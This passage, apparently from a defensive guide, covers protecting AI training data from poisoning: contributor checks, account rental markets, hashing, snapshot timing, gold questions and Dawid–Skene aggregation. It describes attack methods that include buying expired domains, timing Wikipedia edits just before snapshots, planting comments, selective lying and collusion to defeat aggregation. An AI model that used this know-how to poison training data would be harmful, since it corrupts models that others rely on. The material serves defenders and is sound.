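If the share of malicious contributors falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the same detector flags about as many honest people but far fewer offenders, so its precision drops from 84% to 5%. Precision measured in a test with the higher share is therefore a poor guide to precision in a project with the lower one.

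When malicious contributors are rare, the detector also needs less recall, because there is less poison to remove. With ten malicious contributors, 90% recall is enough to leave only 100 poisoned samples. The collector could then require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, which would lower recall but protect honest contributors. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

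A collector who wants a certain precision can work backwards to the highest acceptable false-positive rate:

maximum false-positive rate = recall × (malicious ÷ honest contributors) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With 50 malicious contributors, 9,950 honest ones, 98% recall and a target of 50% precision, the highest acceptable false positive rate is 0.98 × (50 ÷ 9,950), or about 0.5%. The detector could flag up to 49 honest people, one for each malicious contributor it catches. For 90% precision, the limit is about 0.05%, or five honest people. The original 199 false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only prompts someone to look at the account, but they are much harder to justify if a flag means losing paid work.

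Combining two checks can improve either recall or precision, but usually not both. Suppose each has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. If the collector flags anyone who fails either check, recall rises to 99.75%, but the number of honest people flagged nearly doubles to 394. If the collector flags only those who fail both, it flags only four honest people, but recall drops to about 90% and nearly 490 poisoned samples remain. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

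### Why "99% accurate" says little

When nearly everyone is honest, a detector can have high accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that are correct, without catching anyone. In the example with 50 malicious contributors, a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 9,950 of 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%. The detector with 95% recall has an accuracy of only 98%, because its 199 false alarms count as errors.

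A detector with 99% accuracy can have any recall from zero to 100%, because it can make 100 mistakes among the 10,000 contributors and only 50 contributors are malicious. It might catch all 50 and wrongly flag 100 honest contributors, which would leave no poisoned samples in the data. Or it might miss all 50 and wrongly flag 50 honest contributors, which would leave all 5,000 poisoned samples.

A detector's developer may instead report accuracy on a test set that is half malicious. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be 99% accurate both on that test set and in the example. In the example, it would leave 50 poisoned samples in the data on average, which meets the target of 100, but it would also flag about 100 honest people, twice the number of malicious ones. To judge whether a detector is good enough, a collector needs to know its recall and false-positive rate,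 the likely share of malicious contributors and how much poison they could submit.

### Percentages and counts in a growing dataset

In a dataset of one million samples, a target of "no more than 0.01% poisoned" is the same as a target of "no more than 100 poisoned samples". The 100-sample target is stricter in larger datasets. In the next table, 0.5% of submitted samples are poisoned in every case.

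| Dataset size | Poisoned samples submitted | Recall needed to leave 0.01% | Recall needed to leave 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 500,000 | 98% | 99.98% |

With 98% recall, the largest dataset would meet the percentage target but still contain 10,000 poisoned samples. The two targets also require different recall if the attack stays the same size while the dataset grows. If a group submits 5,000 poisoned samples to a dataset of 100 million, only 0.005% of the dataset is poisoned, which meets the percentage target without any detection, but the absolute target still requires 98% recall.

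For backdoors, the absolute target is usually better, given the results of Souly's and Pallakonda's teams. More clean data doesn't reliably dilute a backdoor and can even strengthen it, as Clarke's experiments showed.

A percentage is more suitable for poison that makes a model generally worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones that had the same design and amount of training. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and found that it approximately followed a power law:

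harm ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the poisoned share cuts the harm to a quarter if a is 2, but only to about 71% if a is 0.5. Halder's team proved that a should generally be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, but the fitted values were not whole numbers and changed with model size and during training. A developer would therefore have to estimate both constants with trial runs on a similar model. The tolerable share is then (tolerable harm ÷ C)^(1/a), and multiplying it by the size of the dataset gives the tolerable number for the recall formula.

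The division between backdoors and general damage isn't perfect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a covert attack on a model's opinions whose success depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. A collector who doesn't know which attack to expect can calculate both limits and use the smaller one.

Checking whether the filtered data meets an absolute target becomes harder as the dataset grows. Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling and manual inspection are less likely to find a small, fixed amount of poison in a larger dataset. If 100 poisoned samples remain in a million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing even one. If the same 100 remain in a dataset of 100 million, the chance is about 0.1%. In both cases, the reviewer would still have to recognise the sample as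 poisoned.

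## Checking accounts and sources before accepting data

Because spot checks can easily miss a small amount of poisoned data, it helps to control who can contribute and how much. Paid platforms have the most ways to do this, because they can ask for documents, set tests and close accounts. A developer who copies text from the public web has no accounts to check and has to judge the source instead.

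### Identity and qualification checks

An identity check ties an account to a real person. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, reports in its investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* that people joining platforms such as Outlier, which Scale AI runs, give their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. This makes it harder for one person to open several accounts or return under a new name after a ban, because each extra account requires somebody else's documents. A saboteur who works under their own name will still pass, because the check doesn't reveal intentions.

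A qualification check requires contributors to prove they have a degree or pass an entry test made of gold questions. It keeps out people who can't do the work, including many spammers, but a skilled saboteur can answer the test honestly and submit malicious data afterward.

Scale's work for Google shows what can happen when these checks are weak. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 report by *Inc.* magazine, which drew on internal documents and interviews. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with authorities in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, all labelled spam in the documents. A former manager who reviewed submissions told *Inc.* that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees. The manager also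 recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to their team. Some spammers Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Contributors may have submitted the spam described in the documents without much of it reaching Google, since Scale's reply concerns the data it delivered. Most of these contributors probably wanted easy money and had no interest in damaging a model, but a saboteur would have got in just as easily.

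Scale also told staff in its internal guidelines to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Banning a country takes little effort, but it excludes every honest worker in that country, and people who can disguise their location may get around it.

### The trade in verified accounts

Platforms pay different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Canada. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people arrange to use such accounts. Some members sell accounts that have already passed verification, which they advertise as "ready to task". Others own an account in a country with higher rates, let someone else do the work and split the pay.

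The reporters went undercover twice. They first posed as a resident of Spain, and a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in that person's name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he got ten false accounts a day approved, and his group had about 1,000 members. The reporters also tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then $50 more. The reporters paid the first $100 and received nothing.

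In the second experiment, the researchers advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said that the owner of a Canadian account was already paying him 50%.

This is good evidence that a market exists, but it doesn't show how many Outlier accounts are controlled by people who shouldn't have them. The figures come from sellers, who had reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never obtained a working account. Platforms do catch some of these accounts. One man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud, and he couldn't work out how it had found them. An American student who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun to ban many more people.

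AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company did not answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that Outlier also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" and promptly investigates flagged accounts.

Verification at sign-up can't stop this trade, because the documents may be genuine and the person who supplied them may have agreed to it. Any proof of qualification is transferred with the account. The collector then has the wrong person on record, which can hinder detection even when the work is good. One of the six in Kenya specialised in mathematical problems, and many hired workers may be as competent as the account's owner.

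### Finding accounts that belong together

A collector looks for Sybil accounts by comparing accounts with one another. Two accounts may share a device or network address, pay out to the same bank account, open within minutes of each other, or give suspiciously similar answers.

Shared devices and payment details expose careless operators who run several accounts. These checks work less well against rented accounts, because the platform pays each account's owner, who privately passes a share to the operator. Timing can still help identify a person working alone, who can't work steadily on 40 accounts at once, but it is less useful against a team, which can. Similar answers are the hardest sign to hide, because accounts must give the same wrong answers to swing a majority vote.

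Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, because honest people agree on correct answers anyway. Suppose 10,000 applicants take the same 200-item entry test, with five possible labels for each item. Honest applicants choose the right label 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four wrong labels at random.

1. The chance that two honest applicants pick the same wrong label for an item is 4 × 0.025², or 0.25%. Over 200 items, they share half a mistake on average.
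2. If the collector links any two accounts that share at least five mistakes, only about one honest pair in 6,000 will meet that standard by chance.
3. But 10,000 applicants form almost 50 million pairs, so the rule would wrongly link more than 8,000 pairs.
4. If the standard rises to eight shared mistakes, the number of wrongly linked pairs falls to about three. Two accounts that copied all their answers would share about 20 mistakes, so the rule would still catch them.

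Honest people tend to make the same mistakes on misleading items, so a collector would need a higher standard for treating shared mistakes as suspicious, or would have to ignore items that many people get wrong. An operator can also avoid detection by varying the accounts' answers and lying only on the few items that matter.

Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces false links between accounts. Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* describes a system, built by Google researchers, that finds groups of accounts that share infrastructure, then checks whether a large part of the group uses the same AI-generated template. If so, it closes every account in the group. The researchers built it for video spam, so its accuracy there may not carry over to data work, where all contributors follow the same instructions and honest answers can look alike.

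Closing a whole group of accounts also makes each error more harmful. Family members may share a computer, and students may share a university network. If a platform treats them as one operator, several honest people lose their income.

### Limits on how much one account can supply

A cap on each account's samples forces an attacker to use more accounts:

accounts needed = poisoned samples wanted ÷ (cap × share of malicious accounts the detector misses)

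Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned samples in the final data, and the detector misses 5% of malicious accounts. With a cap of 100 samples per account, the attacker needs 50 accounts on average. A cap of 40 raises that to 125, and a cap of ten raises it to 500. The real gain is smaller because a low cap also leaves the detector fewer samples from each account, so it will probably miss more malicious accounts.

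A cap on the number of examples each person can submit also limits honest contributors. If a project depends on 200 specialists who could each write 500 examples, a cap of 40 cuts the dataset from 100,000 examples to 8,000. Caps therefore suit simple tasks with many workers better than expert tasks with few workers.

They also conflict with the way some platforms pay. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* said Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked 12 of those hours would have less than four minutes per task. Such a bonus rewards rushing and concentrates the data in a few accounts.

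An overall cap doesn't protect a narrow topic. In the earlier example of 100 complaints about one brand of kettle, two accounts with 40 samples each could supply all 80 false labels if contributors chose their own tasks. Assigning reviews at random prevents this, because a group that wanted to label 80% of the kettle complaints would have to label about 80% of the whole dataset. Random assignment takes the collector little effort, but it works only when the collector chooses the items, so it can't help with chatbot feedback or with answers to prompts that contributors write themselves.

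### Waiting before using the data

The collector stores new data for a waiting period before training on it. If an account turns out to be malicious during that period, its stored samples haven't reached a model yet.

The best measurements of how long bad contributions survive come from Wikipedia, where volunteers constantly look for bad edits. Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits to the English edition and measured how long editors took to undo the ones they rejected. Editors undid about half of these within five minutes, roughly two thirds within an hour, and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes before accepting an edit would therefore cut the share of these edits that get through from about 50% to 10%. The percentages leave out bad edits that nobody noticed, so a one-day wait would catch less than 90% of all bad edits.

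Those edits were removed because people read the articles and corrected them. On a paid platform, an answer may sit in storage for a month without anyone looking at it. In that case, waiting helps only if other evidence against the account emerges, such as a failed gold question or a ban. An attacker could also do good work for months before submitting poisoned data, so the waiting period should start at each submission rather than when the account opens.

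Waiting to accept data delays every project, and feedback on a chatbot becomes less useful as the company replaces the model that users were rating. The collector can still pay workers on time and hold back only the data.

### A permanent record of who supplied what

For each sample, the collector should record the contributor's ID, the submission time, the task and the instructions in force at the time. The record should also include a content hash, a short code computed from the data, which changes if anyone alters the data. When the collector combines several people's labels, it should keep the individual votes. When a model rewrites a sample, the new version should carry the original's ID.

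Judging or removing a contributor's work as a whole requires a record of which account submitted each item, though the record doesn't keep anyone out. It can mislead if an account's owner has rented it out or a family shares it, because it then combines several people's work under one name.

Badly kept records can harm the people in them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* recounts Business Insider's discovery that Scale AI managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The documents included lists of workers suspected of cheating and of workers the company had banned by mistake. A list that strangers can edit is poor evidence against anyone, and an honest worker may never learn that they are on it.

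It is difficult to decide how long to keep the record, because a backdoor may not appear until years after collection. Outlier's privacy policy lets Scale keep identity data for up to two years after a contributor last uses the platform, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Images from the platform's screen monitoring are normally kept for seven days. To trace a bad sample, the collector needs a contributor number that lasts as long as any model trained on the data, but not the identity data or the images. It can store the matching name and documents separately and delete them sooner.

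### How much monitoring contributors have to accept

Most of these controls work better when the platform collects more information about its workers, but this data collection has led to a legal challenge in Europe. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main office in the European Union. The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions.

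The complaints raise three issues:

- **Tracking.** Up to 19 trackers allegedly follow people while they work, some of them recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a French group that studies platform work, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. According to noyb, trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also receive workers' data.
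- **Face checks.** Workers have to send an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation.
- **Access to data.** Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says that none received an answer.

Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Scale said it discloses its practices to workers, requires their consent, and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data. As of early November, no regulator had ruled on the claims.

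The consent is less straightforward than that reply suggests. For some projects, Outlier uses a separate tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Popular AI points out that Scale's notice about this tool cites the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis. Workers can refuse, but they then lose the paid sessions on those projects. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

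If noyb wins on advertising trackers, platforms should still be able to detect Sybil accounts almost as well, because this doesn't require sending data to LinkedIn or TikTok. A ruling against repeated face checks would weaken detection more, because an unannounced check during work can catch an owner who has handed the account to someone else, which a single check at sign-up can't do. Unannounced checks are the most direct defence against rented accounts, but they are also among the most intrusive. A platform could limit them to accounts that already look suspicious on other evidence, which would be easier to justify than checking everyone repeatedly.

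Entry requirements also take up workers' time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that, according to workers in five countries, hours spent on training and meetings at Outlier are mostly unpaid. One language worker in Portugal estimated that the job paid about $4 an hour once the unpaid hours were included. Longer tests and more frequent checks would lower that further unless the platform paid for them. They could also drive away honest people with better options.

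### Web content that changes after review

People who write web pages don't register with the data collector, so the collector has to check whether the page it downloads is the same one that somebody reviewed. Carlini and colleagues showed that it often isn't. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every developer who uses one downloads the images again. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download decides what the developer gets.

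Control of an image on the web can change hands because domains expire and anyone may then buy them. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, or in the similar COYO-700M. Old lists are the most exposed, but new ones are also at risk. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for a total of less than $1,000.

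To test whether a small number of poisoned images could do harm, Carlini's team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. The team also bought some expired domains and counted over 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of this attack and found none.

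To let developers detect images that have changed since a dataset was compiled, its maintainers can publish a hash of each image along with its address. The developer hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the two hashes differ. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download tool. Hashes help only if they are checked. Two older face datasets already included them, but nearly all the third-party tools for downloading those datasets ignored them.

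Checking each image against its original hash catches every change, including harmless ones. One dataset had 3.3 million images in 2018, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash, since websites resize and recompress their pictures. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Hashes also can't reveal poison that was already in an image when the curator computed its hash.

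A developer that runs its own web crawl can store each page once, then check and train on that stored copy, so later changes to the page don't affect the training data. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make this difficult for the public image lists.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia has the opposite weakness, because an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Developers are not supposed to crawl the live site, so they use complete copies, called snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. Articles were copied in a fixed order, so Carlini's team could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could do the same and make a malicious edit just before then.

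The researchers combined the errors in their predictions with the time editors took to undo edits, and estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They tested this only on past records and changed nothing on the site. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. An attacker would be unlikely to reach such figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, but a targeted attack would need far fewer articles.

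Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. An attacker who couldn't predict the moment would have to keep the bad edit in place throughout the copying. The researchers estimated the share of articles this protects as

protected share = 1 − (average time to undo a bad edit ÷ duration of the snapshot)

If edits survive for an average of 2.5 hours and the snapshot is spread over 24 hours, capturing articles in random order would protect about 90% of them. The average is much longer than the typical five minutes because a few edits survive for a very long time. This estimate also assumes that the attacker doesn't use Sybil accounts to restore a reverted edit.

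Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold a finished snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. If it accepted corrections from anyone, attackers could use that day to delete good text. The delay would be a minor inconvenience for most developers, who can also impose it themselves by comparing a snapshot with the site's later edit history. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people read or with changes that look correct to a human editor.

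### Planted comments on ordinary websites

Most of the web has no hashes or moderators that a developer can rely on. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to study one way that malicious text could enter training data, through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied the chances of a comment passing each stage and estimated that about 0.13% of attempted comments would reach the training data.

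| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes a filter for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the rest, the researchers replaced real comments on saved pages with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the pages through the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites, so 3.4% would be too high if some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Companies with private filters may also get different results.

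None of these filters checked for planted text. They score a page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article can pass because the article scores well. The English filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, solely because of their language. A developer who wants text in many languages would drop that stage, and the final figure would rise to about 0.33% if the other stages worked equally well for every language.

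Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but an attacker cannot use them to get text into the dataset because Common Crawl saves a page's code before its adverts load.

A developer could therefore defend against this with little effort by removing comments when converting pages to text. This would cut the second stage to almost nothing, but it would also remove useful answers on discussion pages. Graf's team also suggests filtering comments separately from the main article, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find recently added text. Website owners could help by requiring a login and limiting how fast people can post. The team proposed these measures without testing how much poison they would stop.

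### Site owners who poison their own pages

All these defences rely on the website's owner being honest, but some owners now want to damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a campaign called Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026 and asks site owners to hide links in their pages that lead web crawlers to bad training data. The data is code with logical errors and other bugs. A source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. They describe machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it.

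Nobody has published how many sites take part in the campaign or whether it has damaged any model. It appears to aim at general harm rather than a hidden backdoor, so its success probably depends on the share of the training data it can affect. That share would be hard to raise in a large web crawl. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also notes that AI companies filter and review their datasets before training.

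A Reddit group about data poisoning that started in January had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence of poisoned training data, because a search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved even if no model was trained on that page.

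Content hashes don't protect against a willing host, because the page was poisoned from the start, and waiting won't help if nobody corrects the page. A record of where each page came from is more useful, because a developer that recognises one poisoned page can look for others that the same links lead to and exclude them together, much as a platform closes a group of Sybil accounts. The campaign promises a "practically endless stream" of material, so blocking exact copies of known samples would accomplish little. The developer would have to recognise the sources or test the code itself.

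## Scoring contributors by known answers and by agreement

A collector can judge contributors who pass the account checks by their answers. Several methods use only these answers and need no trained model, unlike methods that compare a contributor's labels with a classifier's predictions. The answer-only methods suit labels and ratings, where two people's answers to the same task either match or differ by a measurable amount.

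### Gold questions

A gold question is useful only if careful people agree on its answer and contributors can't tell it from an ordinary task. Liu, Cai and colleagues derived both conditions for preference data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). Many comparisons in preference data have no right answer, and if careful people would split evenly between two replies, one contributor's choice is no evidence of how much effort they made. Liu's team recommends between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions, because contributors can exploit a smaller set.

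To find suitable comparisons, the team used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. Experts can then review these comparisons by hand. The reward model must not be trained on labels from the contributors under test, or it could reproduce their shared errors as "correct" answers.

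Gold questions that look like ordinary tasks also seem to work better than obvious attention checks. Liu's team ran an experiment with 90 workers from Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. Some gold questions were real comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Workers who got all the real comparisons right were more accurate on the remaining tasks than workers who missed at least one. The questions with instructions were less effective at separating good workers from bad ones.

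### A test that stops when the evidence is strong enough

Contributors who are clearly honest or clearly malicious need fewer gold questions than doubtful ones, so a collector can vary the number. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a score after each answer and stops when the score reaches an upper or lower limit. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies this kind of test to an item, to settle its label with as few workers as possible. A collector can also apply it to a contributor's answers to gold questions, to decide whether the contributor is honest.

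In this example, honest contributors answer 95% of gold questions correctly and malicious ones answer 75% correctly, roughly the accuracy of a good worker who lies on one task in five. The collector wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%.

1. Each contributor's score starts at zero. A wrong answer is five times as likely from a malicious contributor as from an honest one (25% against 5%), so it adds ln 5, or 1.61.
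2. A correct answer is slightly less likely from a malicious contributor, so it changes the score by ln(0.75 ÷ 0.95), or −0.24.
3. The collector flags the contributor if the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.001), or 6.86, and clears them if it falls to ln(0.05 ÷ 0.999), or −2.99.
4. While the score is between these limits, the collector asks another gold question.

Thirteen correct answers in a row clear a contributor, and five wrong ones in a row lead to a flag. On average, a malicious contributor's score rises by 0.225 per question and an honest contributor's falls by 0.144. Dividing the average final score by the average change gives the approximate number of questions:

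malicious: (0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99) ÷ 0.225 ≈ 28

honest: (0.999 × 2.99 − 0.001 × 6.86) ÷ 0.144 ≈ 21

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 60 questions per contributor and would flag anyone who got ten or more wrong.

In the earlier example of 10,000 contributors, 50 of them malicious, this test would catch an average of 47.5 of the malicious contributors and wrongly flag about ten honest ones, a precision of 83%. It would also need about 210,000 gold answers in a project that collects only a million ordinary samples.

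These error rates depend on the two assumed accuracies. An honest contributor has less than a one in ten chance of being flagged at 90% accuracy, but about a one in two chance at 85%. A collector should therefore measure how accurate honest contributors are on the actual tasks before setting the limits, and measure again if the tasks become harder.

### How a saboteur passes

A malicious contributor who recognises the gold questions can answer them honestly and sabotage everything else, and adding more questions that they recognise won't reveal the sabotage. Contributors who compare their tasks may notice which questions recur, so the collector needs a large supply of gold questions and should retire old ones.

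Gold questions that contributors cannot recognise still miss narrow attacks. In the kettle example, complaints about one brand made up 1% of the reviews. If the collector drew 28 gold questions at random, the chance that any of them concerned that brand would be only 25%. A contributor who lied only about kettles would almost always look as accurate as anyone else.

The sequential test can also miss workers whose accuracy drops after it ends. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes workers who label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. The test would clear such a worker after about 21 questions and then stop. The collector can restart it at intervals, but each restart may falsely flag more honest workers. After ten tests, about 1% of honest workers would have been flagged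 at least once.

A contributor who knows the pass mark can also aim just above it. Liu's team analysed workers who reduce their effort until they only just earn their bonus. If a worker's standard is fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks exponentially as the collector adds questions. If the worker adapts, it shrinks at best in proportion to 1 ÷ √(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. The analysis concerns people who save effort, but a saboteur can do the same by lying slightly less often than the test can detect.

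Gold questions also don't suit translations or essays, which have many good versions.

### Agreement with the majority

When several people do the same task, the collector can compare their answers with one another instead of with a known answer. Rizoiu and colleagues used the simplest such score, the share of labels that match the majority, on their Brexit labels. It was about 80% in trial batches but fell to 75% and 71% in the first two full batches. The workers responsible had passed Mechanical Turk's own checks, which required at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. Those ratings are weak evidence of quality because employers on the platform rarely reject work.

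The researchers scored each worker by how often the worker's label matched the majority of the other workers' labels on the same text. They flagged everyone below 25% and collected new labels for the affected texts, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches, they admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and a score of 50% or more.

The improvement is good evidence that the flagged workers had supplied bad labels. But those workers were spammers, so the study doesn't show that the score finds saboteurs. The researchers also didn't report how many honest workers fell below the threshold, as people with unusual opinions might.

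The 25% threshold also lets some spammers through. A worker who picked one of the three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time and would usually pass. In the final dataset, 78% of the texts were labelled "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" would match the majority on about 78% of them and pass even the stricter 50% rule. The score mainly catches workers who do worse than chance, for instance by always choosing a rare label.

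### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method avoids this problem by keeping a table of error rates for each contributor instead of a single score. For each true label, the table gives the probability that the contributor will choose each possible answer. Someone who always answers "neither" is easy to spot in the table, because they are right on every text where that is the true label and wrong on all the others.

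The collector doesn't know the true labels, so the method estimates them together with the tables:

1. Start with the majority's label for each item.
2. Fill in each contributor's table by comparing their answers with the current labels.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain labels in proportion to their probability, until the results stop changing.

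For two labels, such as positive and negative, step 3 uses the following formula, as Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set it out:

probability of positive = p × A ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × B)

Here p is the estimated share of positive items. A is the probability of the answers this item received if it is positive, and B is their probability if it is negative. The collector calculates A and B by multiplying the relevant rates of everyone who labelled the item.

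In a small invented case, five people label the same 200 reviews, and the majority calls 100 positive and 100 negative. Step 2 produces these rates:

| Contributor | Answers "positive" when the majority does | Answers "negative" when the majority does |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cara (each) | 95% | 95% |
| Dan and Eve (each) | 95% | 60% |

Ann and Bob call one of the reviews negative, while Cara, Dan and Eve call it positive, so it starts with the label "positive". In step 3:

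A = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0021

B = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0072

With p at 50%, the probability that the review is positive is 23%. The result differs from the majority vote because Dan and Eve often label negative reviews positive, so their "positive" votes are weak evidence. In the next round, the review counts mostly as negative, which slightly raises Dan and Eve's estimated error rates.

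The errors in the table can also suggest intent. Dan matches the majority on 77.5% of all reviews, which carelessness could explain. But nearly all his mistakes go in one direction, whereas someone guessing at random would make them in both. Someone who marks generously would produce the same pattern, so it justifies a closer look but isn't enough to conclude that Dan is malicious.

### Why collusion defeats it

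The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if contributors' mistakes are independent given the true label, and colluders' mistakes are not. In another invented example, three honest people and four colluders label 200 reviews, half of them truly positive. The colluders have agreed to label the same 40 negative reviews positive, and nobody makes any other mistakes.

1. The majority vote gives 140 positive reviews and 60 negative ones, because the colluders win all 40 disputed votes.
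2. Compared with these labels, the colluders are right every time. The honest contributors appear to recognise only 100 of the 140 positive reviews, or 71%.
3. The recalculated probabilities confirm the 40 false labels, and further rounds change nothing.

The collector would end up with the wrong labels and a table in which the honest contributors look like the unreliable ones.

Colluders don't need a majority to do this. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 contributors who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. The colluders gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. As their share grew, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene labels quickly fell to about 50%. The accuracy of simple majority voting fell more slowly and stayed higher until half of the contributors were colluding.

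Dawid–Skene probably did worse because the colluders' correct answers gave them heavy weights. When there are two possible labels, one contributor with an estimated accuracy of 99% outweighs five with an estimated accuracy of 70%. When the simulated colluders made ordinary mistakes on the items they weren't attacking, Dawid–Skene withstood them until they made up about a fifth of the contributors.

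### Disguise by mostly honest answers

A lone saboteur can earn the same heavy weight by answering most tasks honestly. Miao and colleagues found that lying constantly works poorly against Dawid–Skene, because the method soon gives the liar almost no influence. Malicious contributors were more effective when they lied only on items where they could change the result and agreed with everyone else on the rest.

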